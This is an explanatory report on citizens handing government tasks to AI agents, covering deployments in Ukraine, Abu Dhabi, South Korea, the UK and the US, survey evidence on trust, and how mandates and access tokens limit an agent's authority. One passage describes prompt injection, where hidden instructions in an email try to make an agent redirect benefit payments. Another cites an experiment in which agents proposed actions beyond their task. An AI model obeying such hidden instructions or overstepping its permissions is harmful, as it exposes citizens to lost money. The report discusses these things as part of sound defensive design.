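# Trust and verification when citizens delegate government tasks to AI agents

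## What it means to hand a government task to an AI agent

An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task in several steps, such as looking things up, filling in forms and sending requests to other computer systems, and chooses each step based on the result of the last. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to interpret everyday language and write replies. A chatbot may run on the same kind of model, but it only writes replies. Since 2025, several governments have launched agents that order documents or renew licences for citizens, and some citizens have begun using commercial agents to deal with public offices.

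Delegation here means that a citizen hands a government task to an AI agent that acts in the citizen's name. A failed request for a duplicate certificate does little harm, but a benefit claim or visa extension is consequential because, if it fails, the citizen can lose money, legal status or a right, or miss a deadline.

People may be willing to delegate a task to an agent because its chat window is pleasant, its logo official and its replies quick, even if nobody has measured its errors. Whether the agent is worth delegating to depends on how often it gets the task right and what happens to the citizen when it makes a mistake.

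### The steps of delegation

People dealing with a public office usually have to find the right service first, and offices have their own terms for services. South Korea's interior ministry built its assistant, AI Government24, to address this problem. A person who doesn't know the official term for registering a new address can type "I've moved", and the assistant finds the procedure, according to Kim's report on a ministry briefing of 30 June 2026, *12월부터 'AI정부24'로 대화형 민원서류 발급…"프롬프트 공격 대응도 강화"*.

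The next step is to prepare the application by gathering the facts and documents and filling in the form. Someone then submits it. Submission changes the citizen's position, because a mistake that was harmless in a draft becomes a statement the citizen has made to the state. The last step is follow-up, which means checking progress, sending missing papers and answering letters.

Following up on a government request can take longer than all the other steps. Amy Gleason, administrator of the U.S. DOGE Service, a White House technology unit, spent months trying to recover wrongly withheld taxes from the District of Columbia before she tried an AI agent. MeriTalk reported in November 2026 that the agent found the city was waiting for a utility bill as proof of residence, requested the bill, uploaded it and followed up by phone. Gleason did not yet know whether the refund would arrive.

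Services differ in how many of these steps they take over. Some only answer questions and leave the citizen to apply. Others prepare the form or the payment and leave the last step to the citizen. An agent that acts takes the last step too. Ukraine's Diia.AI does this when a user asks for a credit history. It checks whether the user has a free report left for the year, takes the tax number from the verified account, sends the request to the credit bureau and returns a PDF in the chat, according to the Diia team's column in 24 Kanal, *Від цифрової до агентивної держави*. If the request fails for technical reasons, the assistant directs the user to the bureau's website, according to Finance.ua's *У «Дію» додали перевірку кредитної історії*.

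Marta, an invented claimant, works part-time in a bakery and receives housing benefit, a payment towards her rent that shrinks as her earnings grow. Her hours rise from 16 to 24 a week at £12 an hour, so her weekly pay goes from £192 to £288. She has to report the new income and renew her claim by the end of the month, and she asks an AI agent to do both. Her payslip shows £1,152 for four weeks, and the agent enters that as her monthly pay.

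The office's computer converts the monthly figure into a weekly one (£1,152 × 12 ÷ 52) and gets about £266, which is £22 too low. In this made-up scheme, benefit falls by 65p for every extra pound of weekly earnings, so the office pays Marta £14.40 a week too much. The agent truthfully tells her that it has reported the change and renewed the claim. Six months later, the office compares its records with tax data, finds an overpayment of £374 and deducts it from her later payments.

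### Government-run agents, personal agents and systems that decide

Marta could have used either of two kinds of agent. A government-run agent is one the state offers inside its own website or app. It can draw on official records, and the state controls both the agent and the office that receives the application. A personal agent is one the citizen chooses from a company or charity, and it deals with the state from outside. Gleason used a personal agent. It could pursue the citizen's interest across several organisations, in this case a city and a utility, but the office it dealt with had no built-in way to know whose instructions the agent was following. Either kind needs a mandate, a recorded permission specifying what the agent may do, for whom, with which data and until when.

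South Korean call centres show what happens when that permission is missing. Citizens there have begun using AI assistants to phone public bodies. On 13 November 2026 the national health insurer issued guidance that lets its staff play a recorded message and end the call once they have confirmed that an AI is calling, according to Segye Ilbo's *인간상담사에게 한숨쉬며 전화 안끊는 'AI비서'…악성민원인 등극*. The citizen then has to make the call themselves.

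Some services sit between the two kinds. In March, Kakao (2026), the company behind South Korea's KakaoTalk messenger, announced AI National Secretary, a pilot with the interior ministry that issues digital certificates and books public facilities inside the messenger. The state supplies the service and sponsors the agent, while Kakao runs the agent on its own model.

Both kinds of agent differ from the systems with which an agency decides cases, such as the program that worked out Marta's benefit. The agency uses those systems to apply its rules or score its applicants, and the citizen never chose to use them. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) sort the systems that governments use into five classes: hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic. In a hand-coded system, people write the rules and the computer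 applies them. Their standard example is the administration of benefits. Such a system can do harm even when the form is filled in correctly. They point out that a rule refusing benefit to anyone unemployed for more than six months may discriminate against women on maternity leave.

The user of an agent that fills in every box correctly may therefore still get a bad decision. In Marta's case, the calculation was sound, but a wrong entry led to a wrong payment. Evidence about one type of system is also weak evidence about another, yet Rystrøm and colleagues found that 41% of the recent, highly cited papers they reviewed on AI in public administration drew more general conclusions than the systems studied could support.

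### What citizens stand to gain

The case for delegation uses terms from *Administrative Burden* (2018), by the public policy scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan. The book divides the burden of dealing with the state into learning, compliance and psychological costs. Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a service exists and whether one qualifies. Compliance costs are the forms, documents, fees and waiting. Psychological costs include stress, stigma and a sense of powerlessness. Herd and Moynihan argue that these costs determine who receives help and are hardest on people with the least time, money and education.

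An agent could cut each of these costs. Without one, Marta would have to find out which form reports a change of hours and which pay period counts, then find an evening to do it before the deadline. Figures from South Korea's AI Government24 pilot give a rough idea of who needs help with learning costs. Keywords made up 93% of queries, and full sentences made up 7%. The share of full sentences was 10.8% among people in their teens or younger and 8.7% among those over 60. Hwang Kyu-cheol, the official in charge, guessed that teenagers find the terms and procedures unfamiliar and that older people prefer to explain their circumstances. Plain-language search therefore seems to help mainly a small group, since most users already knew roughly what they wanted.

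An agent can also shift a burden onto other people. Staff at the South Korean insurer still need three to five minutes to end a call from an AI assistant, because they fear that it will report an abrupt ending to its user and prompt a complaint. An agent's mistakes can also postpone a burden. Marta saved an evening in the month she delegated, but half a year later she has a debt to understand, a deduction to live with and perhaps a decision to challenge. Together these are a greater administrative burden than filling in the form would have been.

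### How far deployment has gone

Most services that governments describe as agents, or as steps towards them, still only answer questions. Those that act mainly handle documents and routine renewals.

| Service | Status in early December 2026 | What it does | Announced next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diia.AI, Ukraine | On the web since September 2025, in the app since May 2026 | Acts for income and residency certificates and credit reports; prepares payment of traffic fines | More services |
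| TAMM AutoGov, Abu Dhabi | Running since October 2025 | Acts on renewals, bills and appointments | Wider proactive services |
| AI Government24, South Korea | Pilot since 9 March 2026 | Answers, and leads the user to the application | Certificates by chat, due in December 2026 |
| GOV.UK Chat, UK | In the GOV.UK app since spring 2026 | Answers | Further features, undated |
| UK government agent | Development and pilot | Planned to guide, then fill in forms and book appointments | National rollout possible from late 2027 |
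| America.gov, US | Open since 29 September 2026 | Answers | Transactions in 2027 |

The first service that Ukraine's AI assistant could complete was issuing an income certificate. Fedorov, then the minister responsible, explained in *Diia.AI* that users ask for the certificate in the chat and receive it in their account on the state portal. By March 2026 more than 200,000 people had used the assistant and had obtained just over 6,000 certificates, or about three for every hundred users, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* (2026). The number is low partly because the assistant could complete only one service, though it gave guidance on more than 150.

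Residency certificates for adults and children followed in May, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026). The ministry also advertised paying traffic fines in the chat, but it describes the assistant as sending a notice and a payment link, and the citizen makes the payment. The ministry still called the agent an open beta.

Abu Dhabi has delegated more. AutoGov, part of the emirate's public services app TAMM, renews licences, pays utility bills and books routine medical appointments within preferences the user sets, without being asked each time, according to its launch announcement (Department of Government Enablement, 2025). Some of this work is already consequential, because a missed renewal or an unwanted payment can cost money. In January 2026 the department reported that TAMM had 3.8 million users and had completed more than 1.9 million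 cases through conversational AI, but it gave no separate count for AutoGov (Department of Government Enablement, 2026).

The South Korean pilot is the largest by volume. From 9 March to 20 June 2026, the ministry counted 28.48 million users and 30.46 million queries. That is barely more than one query per user, so the user figure may count visits rather than people. Kim's *주민등록등본 등 AI로 신청부터 발급까지...연말부터 '대화형 민원서류 발급' 도입* reports that 11.58 million of the 21.1 million services the assistant recommended led to an application, a rate of 54.9%. This rate does not measure how often the assistant recommended the right service or how many applications succeeded.

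The ministry scheduled December for the move from answering questions to carrying out tasks, starting with high-demand documents such as resident registration extracts and land registers. Users would only need to chat and verify their identity. The AI National Secretary pilot already works this way. The version from the internet company Naver handles about 100 kinds of certificate and 1,200 kinds of facility booking, according to Seoul Shinmun's *“대출 서류 떼줘” 한마디면 AI국민비서가 알아서 척척* (2026). In *'AI for Everyone' to Launch This Year*, Han (2026) reported that SK, Kakao and KT will offer free assistants that make reservations, applications and payments under a separate science ministry project, "AI for All". The launch date is 15 December, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026).

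The UK government has kept its tool for answering questions separate from its planned agent for carrying out tasks. GOV.UK Chat draws its replies from official guidance, tells users when to check the original and offers no advice. Between a quiet release on 26 March and the official launch on 14 May 2026, more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). The UK government's *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home* describes the planned agent, which would be optional and might update a person's driving licence, register them with a doctor and enrol them to vote after they move house. Anthropic, the AI company the government chose to help build the agent, says the first version will serve job seekers, giving career advice and directing them to the right services.

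America.gov opened with information from about 29,000 government websites. Its designers say that in 2027 a person changing their name after marriage will be able to submit the documents without leaving the site, according to FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together*. Blaze News tried the site for taxes, licences, benefits and passports, and found that it cannot yet fill in or file a form (*Taxes, licenses, benefits*, 2026). The site requires no account, which protects privacy but means that it has no verified person to act for. Gleason listed a signed-in version, the ability to do work for users and a progress dashboard as coming steps.

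Delegation is easy for the certificates that Ukrainian and South Korean agents issue, because the state already holds the data and the citizen can tell whether the result is right by reading it. Marta's task has neither advantage, because her new hours exist only on a payslip and the error is in a calculation she never sees. The transactions due in the United States, such as Medicare enrolment, are closer to her case than to a certificate.

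### Trust, reliance and calibrated trust

Research on how people use automated systems predates these services by decades. *Trust in Automation*, a 2004 review by John Lee and Katrina See, is the usual starting point. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Reliance is what the person does, such as letting the agent submit a form or accepting its answer unchecked. Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it. Marta might doubt the agent and use it anyway because the deadline is tonight. In the South Korean pilot, 18.7% of users left while waiting for a reply, and many who wanted a specific document gave up after six seconds, which probably reflects impatience more than distrust.

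Confidence here means only the agent's own estimate of how likely it is that an answer is correct or an application will succeed.

Lee and See's central idea is that trust should match what the system can do. Too much trust leads people to misuse it, and too little leads them not to use it when it would help. A citizen's trust in an agent is calibrated when it matches how often the agent gets the delegated task right. Lee and See also ask how precisely trust reflects differences between the parts of a system and between situations. For example, an agent may be almost flawless at ordering certificates but much weaker at reading payslips, and a citizen who has received ten good certificates from it may trust it equally with both tasks.

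Raising trust in an agent reduces errors only if the agent makes fewer mistakes than people would make themselves, so it is not a goal in itself. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people must report a change of income. Those who do it themselves make a mistake in 5% of cases, and the agent makes one in 10%. If 400 people delegate, there are 40 errors among them and 30 among the rest, or 70 in all. If a friendlier design persuades 700 people to delegate, the total rises to 85. If the agent made mistakes in only 2% of cases, the same increase in delegation would cut the total from 38 to 29.

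Governments most readily publish figures on people's willingness to delegate. Abu Dhabi's department reports 92.5% user satisfaction with TAMM, and the South Korean ministry reports its 54.9% figure. Ukraine's acting minister of digital transformation, Oleksandr Borniakov, speaks of a future in which "government service becomes invisible". That may be harmless when someone requests a certificate, but when someone claims a benefit, it removes the signs by which they could tell a good agent from a poor one.

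People will not get those signs quickly from experience either. Marta's agent had made the mistake, but her claim went through and the money came on time, so for six months every payment gave her another reason to trust the agent.

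## What citizens say they would delegate

Few people have handed an AI agent a government task that could make them lose money or legal status, so most evidence of willingness comes from asking people to imagine doing so. Two large surveys published in 2026 seem to conflict. In one, only about a third of people expect governments to use AI fairly and openly, while in the other, 60% would be comfortable with an AI that acts for them.

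### Expectations of government AI

The figures on fairness and openness come from the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026). In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, surveyed people in its member countries about trust in public institutions. It asked how confident they were, from 0 to 10, that government agencies using AI in the future would achieve six outcomes. Two are benefits: services better tailored to individual needs, and lower costs. Four are safeguards: protecting personal information, keeping human oversight and the final say in critical areas, being open about where AI is used, and treating people fairly.

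If a score of 6 or more counts as confidence, 35% of people were confident of none of the six outcomes, 25% of one or two, 19% of three or four, and 22% of five or six. Confidence was highest for better-tailored services (43%) and lower costs (42%), followed by human oversight (37%), fair treatment (35%), transparency (34%) and the protection of personal information (32%).

AI partly explains the low figure for data protection. When OECD researchers asked whether a public agency would use personal data only for legitimate purposes, without mentioning AI, 52% thought it likely. AI may not account for the whole 20-point gap, because the two questions differ in other ways. For example, an agency could use data only for legitimate purposes and still have it stolen.

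Doubt is most common among people who could gain most from help with forms. Among people with less formal education, 42% expected none of the six outcomes, compared with 28% of the highly educated. The share was 41% among people aged 50 and over and 24% among those under 30. It was also above 40% in the United Kingdom, while South Koreans were notably more hopeful.

The 35% includes anyone who chose the midpoint, 5, for every outcome or answered "don't know" six times, so not everyone in this group opposes government AI. Neutral and "don't know" answers together reached 25% on some items.

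### Comfort with an agent that acts

The 60% figure comes from an online survey of people in 44 countries by Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a firm that sells advice to governments (Carrasco, Littig and colleagues, 2026, *Citizens Are Open to Public AI Services. Governments Must Seize the Opportunity*). Respondents described themselves as regular internet users, and 64% used AI tools at least once a week. BCG describes the results as representative of the general population, but the sample leaves out people who rarely go online, some of whom depend heavily on public services.

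The survey asked people how comfortable they were with several uses of AI in government. Comfort was highest, at 66%, for chatbots, assistants or agents that provide information and services around the clock. Sixty percent were comfortable and 33% uncomfortable with AI that understands a person's circumstances, identifies the services they qualify for and acts on their behalf. Comfort was lowest for automated decisions on whether someone gets approval or access to a service, with 52% comfortable and 41% uncomfortable.

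Carrasco and colleagues also report that 65% of people want a human involved. This figure includes both people who want a human in every transaction and people who would leave simple services entirely to AI and want a human only for complex ones. The second preference was the most common in every region, at between 40% and 46%. Another 22% of people would let AI handle both simple and complex services, a share that ranged from 17% in Europe to 33% in the Middle East and Africa.

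A preference for having people handle complex services would not necessarily have protected Marta, the invented claimant whose agent entered four weeks' pay as a month's. Reporting new hours and renewing a claim looks simple, and the error was one wrong number. A simple task can still have serious consequences, but the survey asked only about complexity.

BCG then asked what permission people would give an AI agent, and grouped the answers by self-rated AI skill. The table shows the share at each skill level who would let an agent take action. The rest would let it only view information, would give it no permission, or didn't know.

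| Self-rated AI skill | Share of sample | Act only after approval | Act alone within limits | Would let it act, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| Basic | 29% | 39% | 7% | 46% |
| Intermediate | 37% | 48% | 9% | 57% |
| Advanced | 21% | 50% | 14% | 64% |
| Expert | 6% | 40% | 18% | 58% |

When each row is weighted by its share of the sample, about 53% of respondents would let an agent act. About 43% would only allow it if they approved each action, and 10% would let the agent act alone within limits. That 10% is less than half the 22% who accept AI working without people on every kind of service. The same respondents seem more cautious about an agent they would authorise themselves.

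Willingness to delegate rises with AI skill until the expert level, where it falls by six points. Carrasco and colleagues attribute this fall to deeper knowledge revealing more risks. That is possible, but experts are also the group most willing to let an agent act alone, and 59% of them think the benefits of government AI outweigh the risks, compared with 9% of people with no AI skill, so experts seem more divided than afraid. They also make up only 6% of the sample and rated their own skill, so the fall is weak evidence about what people will want as they learn more.

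### Why the surveys seem to disagree

OECD respondents predicted whether government agencies would do well, while BCG respondents said how they would feel about a service whose description already included a benefit, such as finding entitlements. A person can like the idea of an agent that claims every benefit they are owed but doubt that their own government will build it well. The OECD questionnaire also asked people to consider both benefits and risks before they answered.

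The surveys also cover different countries. BCG's sample included Nigeria, India, Indonesia and the Gulf states, and its respondents were most comfortable in the Middle East and Africa and most cautious in Europe. Many OECD members are European, and the OECD average weights countries equally, so Iceland counts as much as the United Kingdom.

In a separate 2024 OECD survey, 40% of respondents thought that using AI to help process and approve applications for social programmes was good for users, 25% thought it was not, and 30% were uncertain. On BCG's closest question, about automated decisions on access, more people were in favour (52%), but more were also against (41%). The main difference is that far fewer of BCG's respondents were undecided, perhaps because they use AI more.

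An experiment in the United Kingdom shows how much a description can change people's opinions of AI in government. For *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) had 1,198 people read short accounts of tax administration, welfare approval and risk assessment for bail. Some accounts described officials doing the work, and others described AI doing it and stressed the benefits. The rest added a paragraph to the AI account about one of three problems: the state might come to depend on AI, people might be unable to challenge its decisions, or nobody could see how it reached them.

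Reading only about the benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also raised people's sense that they were losing control from 4.14 to 4.50 on a seven-point scale. When one paragraph about a problem was added to the benefits, trust fell below the level for human officials, and the sense of lost control rose to about 5.4. Depending on the problem, 66% to 71% of these readers wanted the state to use less AI.

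The comparison is a little unfair to AI, because no version included a paragraph on the failings of human officials, such as delay or inconsistency. Wuttke and colleagues also measured opinions about government systems, and nobody in the experiment delegated a task. Still, the experiment suggests that people will report more comfort when a survey question mentions only a benefit than when it also mentions a risk.

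The OECD results are therefore good evidence of what people in its member countries expect governments to get right, and they show that more people expect efficiency gains than trust the safeguards. BCG's results are better evidence on delegation, and suggest that regular internet users are open to an agent acting for them, though most of those who would allow it want to approve each action. Neither survey shows how many benefits claimants would let an agent report their income.

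### Which tasks people would hand over

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 adults in the United States how much of a task an AI should do if it could do all of it. Each person judged nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, drawn from a list of 45 that included booking travel, managing medication and tracking a budget. None of the 45 involved government. The closest were scheduling appointments, preparing reimbursement claims and managing credit.

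People would hand over the entire task in 15% of answers and none of it in 16%. The other answers were "a little" (18%), "a moderate amount" (26%) and "a lot" (26%). Willingness to delegate was highest for travel and communication and lowest for mental health. Opinion was split on personal finance, the area most like dealing with a tax or benefits office, where people would hand over everything in 17% of answers and nothing in 19%.

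Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of how much people would delegate. A one-point rise in trust went with a rise of almost half a point in delegation, both on five-point scales. People who had already used AI for the task were also more willing to delegate it. Concern about privacy was among the highest for finance, but it had no separate effect on delegation once Wheeler and colleagues had accounted for trust and the other factors.

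The stakes had no separate effect either. After accounting for trust in the agent, people who thought the results of a task mattered more for their long-term well-being were about as willing to delegate it as people who thought they mattered less. High stakes may still reduce delegation indirectly, by lowering trust. But the result gives little support to the hope that citizens will avoid delegating tasks simply because they are consequential.

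People who were willing to use AI also described in their own words how it should do the task. Some set clear limits, like the participant who wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before confirming one. The researchers stress this wish to keep authority, but only 9% of the descriptions explicitly reserved review, approval or a final decision for the person. BCG's respondents, who were offered approval as an option, chose it far more often. People may want the right to approve an agent's actions but not think to ask for it, which is a reason to include it by default.

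This sample was also unusually familiar with AI. Everyone had used it, and 62% had a positive view of it. The tasks were hypothetical, so no one faced the consequences of an error. Neither this survey nor the British experiment varied who supplied the AI, so neither shows whether people would rather delegate a benefit claim to the state's agent or to one they chose themselves.

### The safeguards people ask for

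BCG asked respondents to pick the two measures that would most increase their trust in government AI. Publishing how well the AI performs, a right of appeal to a human reviewer and regular independent audits were each chosen by 33% or 34% of respondents. Certification by a regulator, independent testing before launch and detailed technical documentation were each chosen by between 23% and 29%.

Carrasco and colleagues conclude that citizens favour accountability they can see, but the data support this only weakly. Respondents could choose up to two of six options, so random choices would give each option about 33%, or less if some people chose only one. The most popular safeguards are close to that level, and the first and last options are 11 points apart.

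Testing before launch also deserves more weight than its popularity suggests. A test on payslips that cover four weeks could have caught the error before Marta used the agent, whereas an appeal helps her after the office has deducted money from her benefit. People's preferences among safeguards can help decide what to explain to them, but are a poor guide to which safeguards prevent the most harm.

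The British experiment gives stronger evidence that people care about appeals, because reading that AI decisions might be hard to challenge reduced trust in government. In the OECD survey, people who expected their government to regulate new technology well were confident of 0.75 more of the six outcomes, on average, than otherwise similar people. No other view of government was as strongly linked to confidence in the outcomes, though general optimism might partly explain the link.

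### From what people say to what they do

None of these studies checked whether people later used an agent. The nearest evidence on actual delegation comes from a trivia competition in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), which put 23 experienced players into nine teams. Each team chose AI teammates from a pool of 16 agents and had to discover the agents' abilities by playing.

The players made two kinds of decision. On some questions, an AI could answer by itself, and a wrong answer could cost the team points and its chance at the question. Players could mute the AI only before they heard the question, so leaving it on meant delegating without seeing its answer. On other questions, the players answered first, then saw two AI answers with explanations and gave a final answer. People make the first kind of decision when they use AutoGov, Abu Dhabi's service that renews licences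 without asking each time. They make the second kind when Ukraine's Diia.AI shows them a traffic fine and leaves the payment to them.

The AI's recent accuracy had the strongest influence on whether players muted it. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AI on throughout. But only 9% of the 387 decisions came at the best moment, and 73% came too late, when the AI might already have lost them points. Early mutes came almost ten questions too soon on average.

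On about half of the questions where players saw AI answers, they had no answer of their own or were unsure. In those cases they adopted an AI answer 96% of the time, and that answer was right 73% of the time. When the two AIs disagreed, teams' rate of picking the right one rose from 27% to 75% as the rounds went on.

Losing a trivia game doesn't put anyone's rent at risk, and the game's writers designed the questions to catch AI out. The agents also ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken. The role of feedback carries over best to government tasks. Players learned within minutes whether an answer was right, but were still slow to withdraw trust from a poor agent. Marta had no such feedback for six months. She is also likely to be like the unsure player most of the time, since people delegate forms partly because they don't know the rules.

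Many of BCG's respondents wanted the right to approve each action, but this protects people only if they refuse bad requests, and they may approve many they should have stopped. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent sometimes proposed actions that overstepped its task. Participants approved between 40% and 67% of the overstepping actions they saw in permission prompts, depending on how the agent's permissions were set up.

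Records show that people already use AI for consequential matters. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) lists 84 surges in demand for public services in 11 countries that officials or reputable outsiders attributed to AI. Courts and legal services were the largest group, with 19 cases, and benefits and social protection accounted for nine. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blame AI-written claims for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. People there contest more refusals because it has become easy, although there is no evidence that they win more often.

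In nearly all of these cases, people had AI write the text and handled the rest of the process themselves. Schmitz and colleagues found no clear sign of agents navigating government websites on their own, but note that their method could miss this because an agent's entry on a short online form looks the same as a person's. Calls from AI assistants to South Korea's health insurer suggest that some citizens have since delegated more than writing.

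Figures for government-run agents are too limited to establish how much citizens would delegate. Neither Ukraine's certificate count nor Abu Dhabi's total of completed cases shows how many people choose to let an agent act without asking them first.

The history of online government services is another reason not to treat opinion as a forecast of use. Between 2016 and 2026, average use of the services in BCG's survey rose by 15 percentage points, while net satisfaction with them fell by 13. People use a public service because they need what it provides, and it often has no competitor. If an agent becomes the quickest way to report a change in income, many people will probably use it whether or not they trust it.

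## Giving the agent authority and setting its limits

Someone who uses an agent because it is quick, without trusting it much, needs limits that hold even when they don't check its work. A mandate, which records what the agent is permitted to do, can set some of these limits, because an agency that can read the mandate can refuse any request it doesn't cover. It doesn't prevent mistakes in permitted tasks, though. Marta wanted her agent to report her earnings, so no mandate would have stopped it from entering four weeks' pay as a month's.

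### What a mandate contains

Marta first signs in to the benefits office, or to an identity service that the office accepts, so that the office knows the permission comes from her. She then names the agent and the company that runs it, and chooses what it may do, which of her data it may use and when the permission ends. The office records the permission. She can later see in her account which agents have access and cancel any agent's access.

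When the agent submits the renewal, the office itself checks that the permission is genuine and still valid, that the program making the request is the one Marta named, and that the permission covers this action. If any check fails, the office does not add the submission to her claim.

Offices already need similar evidence from human representatives. The UK government's *How to check whether someone has delegated authority* (pre-release version, March 2026) sets out rules for digital identity services that want official certification. Evidence of authority must identify the representative and the person represented, and show what the representative may do, when they received permission, and any conditions, such as an end date or a maximum value. A mandate for an AI agent needs a few more fields, because software can read and send large amounts of information quickly and may pass work to other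 software.

| Field | Marta's mandate |
|---|---|
| Person represented | Marta, with her claim number |
| Agent | The assistant's name, the company that runs it and an identifier for Marta's own copy |
| Allowed actions | Report new earnings; renew the housing benefit claim |
| Forbidden actions | Change bank details or address; withdraw the claim |
| Data | Her current claim and her payslips since her hours changed |
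| Conditions | One report and one renewal, each after Marta approves the figures |
| Passing work on | Other software may read a payslip but may not submit anything |
| Start and end | From the day she signs until the renewal deadline |
| Cancellation | In her benefits account or by phone |

Forbidding certain actions matters most if someone tampers with the agent. An email or web page might contain hidden instructions to send Marta's benefit to another bank account, an attack called prompt injection. Even if the agent obeyed, the office would reject the request.

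An office can enforce only the conditions it can check. WE BUILD's *Trusted Identities for AI Agents* (2026), a proposal from a European digital identity consortium, gives the example of an agent told to buy shoes of a particular model, in size 37, for up to €100. A shop can check an order against each of those limits. The benefits office can likewise check that Marta's agent sends one renewal before the deadline, but it can't check that the reported pay is correct unless it already has her payslip or tax data.

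Agencies also have to decide how much proof to demand. The UK guidance ranks an email, letter or PDF without security features as low-strength evidence because it is easy to forge. Medium-strength evidence needs a unique detail such as a reference number. If it is digital, it also needs either cryptographic protection against alteration or an entry on a list that a public body controls. Higher-strength evidence must uniquely identify both parties.

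Someone can present a valid permission without being the representative it was given to. In the guidance's example, a traveller gives a companion a four-digit code for changing their holiday booking, but anyone who guessed the code could change it too. An AI agent raises the same problem, because a thief might copy its credentials and use them in another program. The office therefore needs to check the agent's identity as well as the permission.

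### Why sharing a password fails

The quickest way to let an agent act is to give it the citizen's password. MeriTalk reported that Gleason, who used an agent to pursue her tax refund, pointed out that this can give the agent the same access as the person, even if the person wants it to do only a few tasks. With Marta's password, the agent could read old letters, change her bank details or withdraw her claim. She would have to change the password to end the agent's access, and she would have no list of the programs that had the password.

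The office would also have no reliable way to tell who had acted. South (2025) calls this impersonation in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for signing in online. An agent's requests often look the same in the records as the user's own. If the office later tried to find out who had reported £1,152 a month, its records would show only that Marta had signed in.

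The UK tax authority, HMRC (2026), prohibits customers from sharing their sign-in details for any purpose and prohibits anyone else from requesting them. If a tax app collects the password on its own sign-in page, HMRC treats this as sharing. Customers may still save a password in their own browser.

HMRC's terms also ban software that imitates a person by clicking through web pages or copying data from the screen, whether to read data or enter it. Some personal agents work this way. The ban appears to apply even if the citizen signs in and then lets the agent take over.

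HMRC may block an account when it detects unsafe access, and it acknowledges that this could disrupt tax filing and put people at risk of penalties. A taxpayer could therefore be fined because of how a company built its agent. HMRC also recognises that some of these workarounds arose where no secure alternative existed, and in May it promised clearer rules on automation later in 2026.

An agency may struggle to apply such a ban consistently. According to South, it is nearly impossible for a website to distinguish an agent operating a browser from the agent's user. Under a proposal called Web Bot Auth, agent companies would attach a cryptographic signature to their agents' web requests. The agency could then tell which company's agent was visiting its website, but not whether the citizen had authorised the visit.

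### How access tokens work

HMRC's approved alternative is the access token, a temporary digital pass that lets a program make certain requests for one user. It follows OAuth 2.0, a standard that many websites use to connect accounts. According to HMRC's *User-restricted endpoints*, the taxpayer signs in with HMRC directly, so the program never receives the password. The taxpayer also chooses the program's "scopes", the kinds of access it will have. HMRC then issues the token, and the program attaches it to each request.

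Each token lasts four hours. The program can renew it with a second, single-use token, but after 18 months the taxpayer has to give permission again. The UK environment department (Defra) uses the same system with limits of one hour and 12 months, according to its *User-restricted endpoints*.

These periods make sense for accounting software that files returns throughout the year, but Marta needs her agent for only a day or two. An 18-month permission would let it act long after she had forgotten about it. A scope also covers a kind of action, such as sending earnings reports, and may not limit the agent to one report. Her mandate therefore has to be shorter and narrower than a typical token.

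A token may also carry little information about the agent. South notes that an agent's identity is often just the number a program receives when it registers with a service. The paper recommends tokens that name both the user and the agent, so that the office can record that Marta's agent sent the report with her permission. These records matter when someone has to trace a mistake.

Agents can also pass work to other agents. Marta's assistant might use a specialist program to read her payslip, and that program should have access to nothing else. The assistant can request a narrower token from the central service that issued its own. This is slower, but the service keeps control and can cancel the token easily. Some token formats let the assistant create the narrower token without contacting the service, but a cancellation may not reach every program that holds a copy.

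South describes cancellation in such systems as largely unsolved. Marta might press "cancel" and see the assistant disappear from her account while a program further down the chain still has access. Until standards fix this, South suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a permission. If Marta's mandate allows only one renewal, a delay in cancelling it can do little damage after the agent has sent that renewal.

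When permissions are narrow, the citizen has to approve more of them. South warns that one person could have dozens of agents making thousands of decisions a day, and that people faced with constant requests start approving them by reflex. In the earlier experiment with permission prompts, people approved many overstepping actions, which suggests the danger is real.

The paper's proposed remedy is to let people approve a general instruction in ordinary language, which software then turns into specific permissions. Marta might write "sort out my housing benefit". The office could reliably enforce the resulting permissions, but the software might translate her instruction incorrectly. If it added permission to change her address, she would have granted a power that she never considered. She would need to see the specific permissions too, described briefly enough that she would read them.

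### Comparison with human representatives

People have long let others deal with the state for them. The UK guidance describes three ways for a representative to get authority. The person being represented can delegate it. In the guidance's example, Bryan signs a power of attorney that lets his son Pete manage his property and finances. A representative can assert it, as a mother does when she opens a savings account for her child. A court or another third party with the legal power to do so can appoint a representative.

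Delegation is the natural model for an AI agent, because if an agent could assert its own authority, any program could claim to act for Marta. But a power of attorney is much broader than her task requires. Pete can sell Bryan's house and buy a flat in Bryan's name, and Bryan has to rely on Pete's judgement for decisions that nobody could list in advance. Bryan may have known Pete all his life, and a court can hold Pete responsible for what he does, but neither is true of a program.

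An authorised tax agent, such as an accountant, is a closer comparison. According to HMRC's *Issue 136 of Agent Update*, a letter of authority must include the customer's name, address, tax reference and signature, and the agent's name and address. The accountant signs in with their own account and can see only the data of clients who have authorised them. HMRC therefore knows whose tax it is and who is handling it.

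The accountant usually works for a firm and, under the guidance, represents both the client and the firm. A personal agent is in a similar position, with the company or charity that runs it in place of the firm. But under the guidance a human representative might become accountable for what they do, and nobody can hold a program accountable in that way. A mandate that names only the program would leave the office with nobody to contact, so the mandate has to name the organisation too.

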